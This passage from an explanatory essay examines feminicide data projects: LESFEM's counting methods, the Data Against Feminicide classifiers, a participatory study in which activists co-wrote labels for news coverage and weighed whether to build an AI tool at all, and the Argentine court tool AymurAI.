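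Silvana Mariano, who directs LESFEM and co-founded Néias, told Cruxên and colleagues in 2023 that the digital tools and the sharing of experiences had helped her own colleagues make better use of their time. Her statement appeared in a brief by members of the project, and it does not show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from meeting other activists.

LESFEM's own report, a more independent source, counts 6,904 completed and attempted feminicides in Brazil in 2025. Mariano and colleagues describe how the laboratory searched Google and the online press, had a second researcher review each record, and compared the list with the national security database. Python programs flag possible duplicates, but a researcher decides which records to keep.

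The report does not mention Email Alerts. LESFEM may still use them as part of its press monitoring, since a short account of methods need not name every tool. But the laboratory helped design the system, and its detailed description of its own work does not present the alerts as a distinct part of it. This is weak evidence that LESFEM does not rely heavily on them, and it leaves Mariano's earlier statement as the main sign of their value to the laboratory.

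There is even less evidence for Kenya. Data Against Feminicide developed a Swahili classifier with Femicide Count Kenya but gives no accuracy figures for it in its user guide. No published account shows whether the classifier helps the Kenyan group find more cases or spend less time searching.

No published study compares the project's classifiers with current large language models, either. Suresh's experiments covered only word counts and the sentence encoder, both now old technology. The hybrids were worst at distinguishing among victims, killers and other people in an article, which current language models do far better. These models could help most with stories such as the Potter trial, where a woman is central but the victim was a man.

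Running a large model on every story that matches a query would cost more than running a logistic regression. The team could keep the simple classifier, lower its threshold and have a language model check only the stories that pass. It could compare the two approaches on the labeled articles it already has, 742 for police killings and 679 for the Sovereign Bodies Institute's cases, but it would need a trial on live news to see which stories reach activists' inboxes.

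## What happens when communities also shape the labels, and may decide against AI?

Activists who count feminicides from the news rely on articles that often blame the victim or present her death as an isolated event. In *(Re)victimization, misinformation, and naturalization of gender-based violence in the news coverage*, Aldrete and Gil Vera (2026) review research covering 38 countries and report that studies have consistently found discriminatory language in such coverage.

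In late 2024, members of Data Against Feminicide began to ask whether technology could help journalists report these killings more responsibly. Yujia Gao and five colleagues presented the resulting study in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Gao had joined the team through Harini Suresh's lab at Brown University, while the others, including D'Ignazio and Suárez Val, had already worked together on the project for five years. The team imagined a model that could flag victim-blaming in an article or recognize better practice, such as connecting a killing to wider patterns of violence. Journalists might learn from it, and activists might use it to hold newspapers to account.

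To train or test such a model, people first have to annotate articles, or label them by hand. For Email Alerts, annotators mainly had to decide whether an article reported a relevant killing. Here they had to judge how the article told the story, using about 20 labels for good and bad practices, such as "victim blaming" or including a hotline number. AI companies often write such labels themselves and pay low-wage workers who apply them but have little say over them. Gao and colleagues wanted the annotators to help write the labels.

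### How participants changed the labels

Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part in at least one stage of the work.

| Stage | People | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, December 2024 | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop, May 2025 | About 30 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| English workshop, July 2025 | 14 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
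| Individual annotation | 28 | $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who annotated at least five articles |

The team drafted the first labels from published guidelines for journalists, which contradict one another. Some news organizations name victims to honor them, while Korean media usually withhold names to protect families' privacy. Among the Apache and some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead is taboo. A label that treated naming as always good or always bad would not suit both these communities and the Latin American activists who carry victims' names at marches.

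At the first workshop, participants joined groups of five to ten people who shared a language. Each person read and labeled up to three articles that the team had taken from Email Alerts, and the group then compared its answers. The facilitators began with an article they had labeled in advance. In one room, participants found six problems that the facilitators had missed. They also asked for labels for photographs and a label for passive sentences that hide the killer's responsibility, which are common in Spanish-language reports.

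Translation caused a less obvious problem. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. Spanish speakers understood it as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. English-speaking annotators would therefore have looked for lurid wording, while Spanish-speaking annotators would have looked for wording that excused the killer. If the team had combined their answers, a model would have learned two different meanings for one label.

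Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing, partly because countries document crimes differently. After this workshop, the team gave up on a single worldwide set of labels and organized the next two workshops by language. Participants could send in articles from their own regions beforehand and worked in groups of three to five, arranged by country or region.

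The smaller groups found problems that an outsider could easily miss. Participants in the Mexican group discussed an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort but described her attacker first as a client and then as a "banker". The draft labels covered disrespect toward victims but not how a reporter can raise a killer's standing while lowering the victim's, so the group proposed labels for how articles describe perpetrators.

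The Caribbean group read a Cuban report about a woman whose former husband allegedly struck her several times with a machete in a *batey*, a poor settlement. One participant had labeled this detail sensational. Another, from Puerto Rico, argued that naming the machete together with the *batey* made its residents seem violent, and that reporters often treat guns differently. The first participant then suggested widening the definition of "othering", the label for language that sets a group apart as alien or inferior.

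### Tactical consensus and what it leaves out

Gao and colleagues call this kind of working agreement a tactical consensus. Participants negotiate labels that are consistent enough for a particular technical purpose and context, without claiming the labels are correct everywhere.

The Spanish-language group agreed on labels more easily. Most of its members came from Latin America, so they could draw on related legal debates and familiar stereotypes, and the team could combine the country groups' proposals. Most members of the English-language group spoke English as a second language, and they lived in countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They spent much of their discussion explaining differences, including over whether "honor killing" and "dowry death" should have their own labels. A participant from Egypt pointed out that English-language reports there are usually more progressive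 than Arabic ones, so labels based on them would misrepresent what most Egyptians read.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of geography, because the Spanish workshop had about twice as many participants and the project had worked with Latin American activists for years. The English group also made useful changes. Its European members noticed that "sensationalism" described an article's tone but not the amount of violent detail, and proposed a separate label for that.

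The same discussion showed that a settled label can hide disagreement. One participant objected to long accounts of the murder. Another, a researcher, shared some of that discomfort but had used such details to work out how the killer had followed, threatened and controlled the woman before her death.

Suppose five annotators read a report that gives the address of a killing. Three mark the address as harmful because it stigmatizes the neighborhood, and two mark it as useful for mapping the violence. A majority vote would record only the harmful label. A model trained on that label would discourage journalists from printing a detail that feminicide monitors enter in their databases. A tool that made reporting more respectful could therefore make it harder to count killings, and the monitors would need a say in that tradeoff.

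Gao and colleagues did not use majority votes to decide the labels, and they question whether a dataset needs a single right answer. Annotation software could save each person's reasons and confidence, and some researchers are developing models that learn from disagreement. Two participants have asked to study the disagreements in this dataset, but the published study does not report how often annotators disagreed. The study provides good evidence that participants changed the labels. It does not yet show whether the changes would make a better tool, because it does not compare a model trained on the participants' labels with one trained on the original draft.

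### Pay, strain and the choice to do less

The team did not pay anyone for the first workshop, partly because 113 people had registered and the universities could not easily handle so many payments. It paid participants in the later stages because relying on volunteers would have favored people with time to spare and added to the unpaid work that many activists already do.

For the individual annotation, people labeled between one and 60 articles each, with an average of 15.5. The flat base payment was meant to value small contributions too, but it meant that those who labeled the most articles earned the least per article. Even with the largest bonus, someone who labeled 60 articles would have earned $190, or about $3 an article, while someone who labeled one earned $40. Gao and colleagues do not say how long an article took, so readers cannot calculate an hourly wage. Some payments arrived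 late, and researchers sometimes advanced the money themselves.

The work was also distressing. During the first workshop, members of one Spanish-speaking group became so angry at headlines that trivialized a killing that they started annotating before the exercise had formally begun. The workshop ended with a breathing exercise and a tribute to victims and survivors. People who later annotated alone could join a group chat and a weekly video call, where they discussed difficult articles, their own work and sometimes personal troubles. One participant wrote that these conversations were "profoundly enriching". The study shows that participants valued the company, but the team did not measure distress, so it is unclear how much the company protected them.

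About 44 people took part in the second round of workshops, and 28 of them went on to annotate articles. Gao and colleagues conclude that more participation is not always better, especially when it means reading about murders. They recommend offering many ways to contribute, from suggesting an article to leading a group, and letting people change roles or stop.

This is sensible, but people who don't have the time, or cannot bear the material, have less influence on the finished dataset. Some of them may be the people closest to the violence. Short discussions about the labels can partly make up for this, because a participant who spends two hours improving a definition may influence the label on every article that others classify with it.

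### Could the participants say no?

In the later workshops, participants had time to discuss whether they wanted an AI tool at all. They considered an imaginary journalist who used AI to revise an article, and wrote down their fears, concerns, hopes and strategies. They came up with many ideas for tools, but also feared that AI would make stories more alike, take the humanity out of the writing and introduce false information. One participant hoped that working on the data and a prototype would teach people to read the news critically, so that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary".

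Gao and colleagues accept a community's decision against AI as a legitimate outcome. They came to see AI development as a chance for people to examine news coverage together, whether or not it led to a tool. Outside the project, *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a taxonomy of challenges to the belief that AI is inevitable, also lists refusal among the ways people can influence technology.

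The project had been less open to deciding against AI at the start. Datos Contra Feminicidio's *Los medios contra el feminicidio* (2024), the invitation to the first workshop, announced a plan to "co-design and build an AI-based tool" with the finished dataset. People who opposed any such tool had little reason to sign up. Gao and colleagues say they wanted to keep the outcome open, and the later discussions suggest they did become more willing to stop. But they describe no vote or other procedure that would have let participants stop them, and they are still testing technical approaches with the data.

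The team changed its design when activists refused to fully automate their databases, but that refusal was only about how much to automate. Nobody has yet tested whether the team would abandon a tool entirely if participants asked it to.

### The case for participation, and its critics

D'Ignazio and colleagues use this work to argue for human-centered AI, starting with the labels. A model that flags bad journalism applies somebody's idea of bad journalism. If a small team writes the labels, its members' assumptions will pass into the model, and users may mistake them for facts. People who know the local press and its stereotypes can correct some of these assumptions, but only if they can change the labels as well as apply them. They should also join before the team settles on a product, because afterward they can only improve something they might not have wanted.

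In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) use the feminicide classifier as an example of this approach. They contrast its uptake among human rights groups with the many AI tools that developers build without consulting anyone, "which lack both users and use". This contrast is too strong, because many activists had already tried services such as Google Alerts, which were designed without them, and co-design with two groups did not prevent Email Alerts from failing others in the 2021 pilot. Participation improved the tool most for the groups whose needs were represented, so it is important to ask who takes part as well as how many.

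Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge that participation can be token or extractive, or come too late to matter. They cite Mona Sloane and colleagues' warning that participation is "not a design fix for machine learning". They also argue that communities need to be able to reject AI, and that large language models make early involvement harder because few organizations can afford to train one.

Participants' role in the annotation study was more than token, since they changed the categories, added articles and led some of the discussions, but they did not control the project. The researchers chose the question, analyzed the transcripts and revised the labels. They also set the payments for individual annotation without consulting the annotators, who knew at the start that they would be paid but not how much.

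Gao and colleagues reply that researchers should sometimes take responsibility for decisions instead of pretending that everyone has equal power. They think asking participants about pay would have burdened them with a question that university budgets and payment systems had largely settled. That is a fair reason not to hold a long consultation, but it does not explain why the team could not have set the rates and announced them before the work began.

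The method is also slow. This process took ten months, while the researchers say a company could define the labels itself and outsource the annotation in a week. The averages imply about 430 completed annotations, covering fewer articles if several people labeled the same one. Splitting the workshops by language doubled the organizing work, and the team had not held a second Portuguese workshop when it published the study. Only 8 percent of participants in the first workshop were Portuguese speakers, so they have had the least influence on the labels, although Brazilian groups are among the project's established partners.

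The researchers reject speed as the main measure of success and count relationships and learning as results. Feedback survey respondents gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their work. These benefits are real, but a short course or a meeting of activists might provide them using fewer resources. The stronger defense of the extra months is that participants found errors, such as the mistranslated example, that would have damaged the data.

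Participants probably agreed more easily because they had similar commitments. The team recruited them through its own network and journalists' organizations, and everyone who answered the survey gave learning about feminist AI as a main reason for joining. Gao and colleagues recognize that these shared commitments reduced conflict. Participants could argue about whether mentioning a machete was sensationalism or othering because they already agreed that both were harmful. A crime editor who regards the weapon as an ordinary fact might reject both labels. Editors would be among the tool's intended users, so the next test of tactical consensus should include some of them.

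Reviews of D'Ignazio's 2024 book *Counting Feminicide* offer an outside view of the wider project, although the book came out before the workshops. Villanueva (2024), writing in a journal for academic librarians, praises the book's evidence from activists and its practical toolkit. Villanueva also notes that D'Ignazio acknowledges the limits of her position as a white American scholar writing largely about the labor of women and queer people in Central and South America.

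In the 2026 review, Yuce is most persuaded by the book's rejection of technosolutionism, the belief that better technology can solve social problems. D'Ignazio opens the chapter on the tools with an invented news item announcing that an "MIT professor has solved feminicide", then describes the slow work of designing with activists. Yuce praises the tools for not promising prediction or automation. That is true of the highlighter but not of Email Alerts, which depends on a classifier, though the project still deserves credit for limiting automation.

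Yuce also asks how such close relationships could work on a larger scale without creating new hierarchies, and how refusal fits with wanting to influence governments. A group may protect women by declining to classify or publish their cases, but officials usually want standardized records before they act. Yuce considers this tension productive and does not expect the book to resolve it.

### AymurAI, a feminist tool inside the courts

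An Argentine project has tried to change the official records themselves. DataGénero, a gender data observatory, began developing AymurAI in 2022 to help courts collect and publish data on gender-based violence. Ivana Feldfeber, a co-founder of DataGénero, is quoted in *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), an article by the science news site SciDev.Net. She said that there is plenty of data on femicides but that "we need to know what happens before a femicide". Some of that information can be extracted from court rulings on threats and assaults.

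The goal came from feminists outside the courts. *Aymur AI measuring gender based violence in Latin America*, from the feminist AI network A+ Alliance, which supported the prototype, traces the project to a DataGénero paper on automation for a "feminist judiciary reform" in Argentina and Mexico. DataGénero then developed the program with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, which had followed an open data policy since 2016, according to *When data makes a difference* (2025), an article from KTH, the Swedish university where one of the collaborators works. The court therefore already wanted to publish data, and the tool made that less work. In the annotation study, by contrast, researchers proposed a tool to people who had not yet decided whether they needed one.

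Court staff make the final decision on each entry, much as activists do with Email Alerts. AymurAI highlights possible details in a ruling, such as information about the people involved. An employee accepts or corrects each one and approves the document, and AymurAI then adds a row to the dataset. It can also remove personal details from a ruling before publication. It does not use a large language model or send data to outside companies.

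The two projects differ most in who controls the running system. University researchers own the servers for Email Alerts, while the Buenos Aires courts run AymurAI on their own servers. Criminal Court 10 proposed the tool and the AI committee of the council that administers the city's courts approved it in September 2025, according to the council's user guide, *Manual de uso AymurAI* (Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, 2026). DataGénero still provides training and technical help, so the courts depend on a small organization for support. The committee's minutes, the council's *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), list other users in three Argentine provinces and in Chile. At the same meeting, Juan Corvalán of the public prosecutor's office said it matters more that a system is sustainable than that it is free.

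Local control makes sense for AymurAI because rulings contain addresses and other details that could endanger victims, but it also gives the state power over a feminist project. The code is open, so DataGénero or anyone else can inspect it and run a copy, but they cannot analyze rulings that a court withholds. Activists can still use newspapers and a spreadsheet to record killings that officials prefer not to count.
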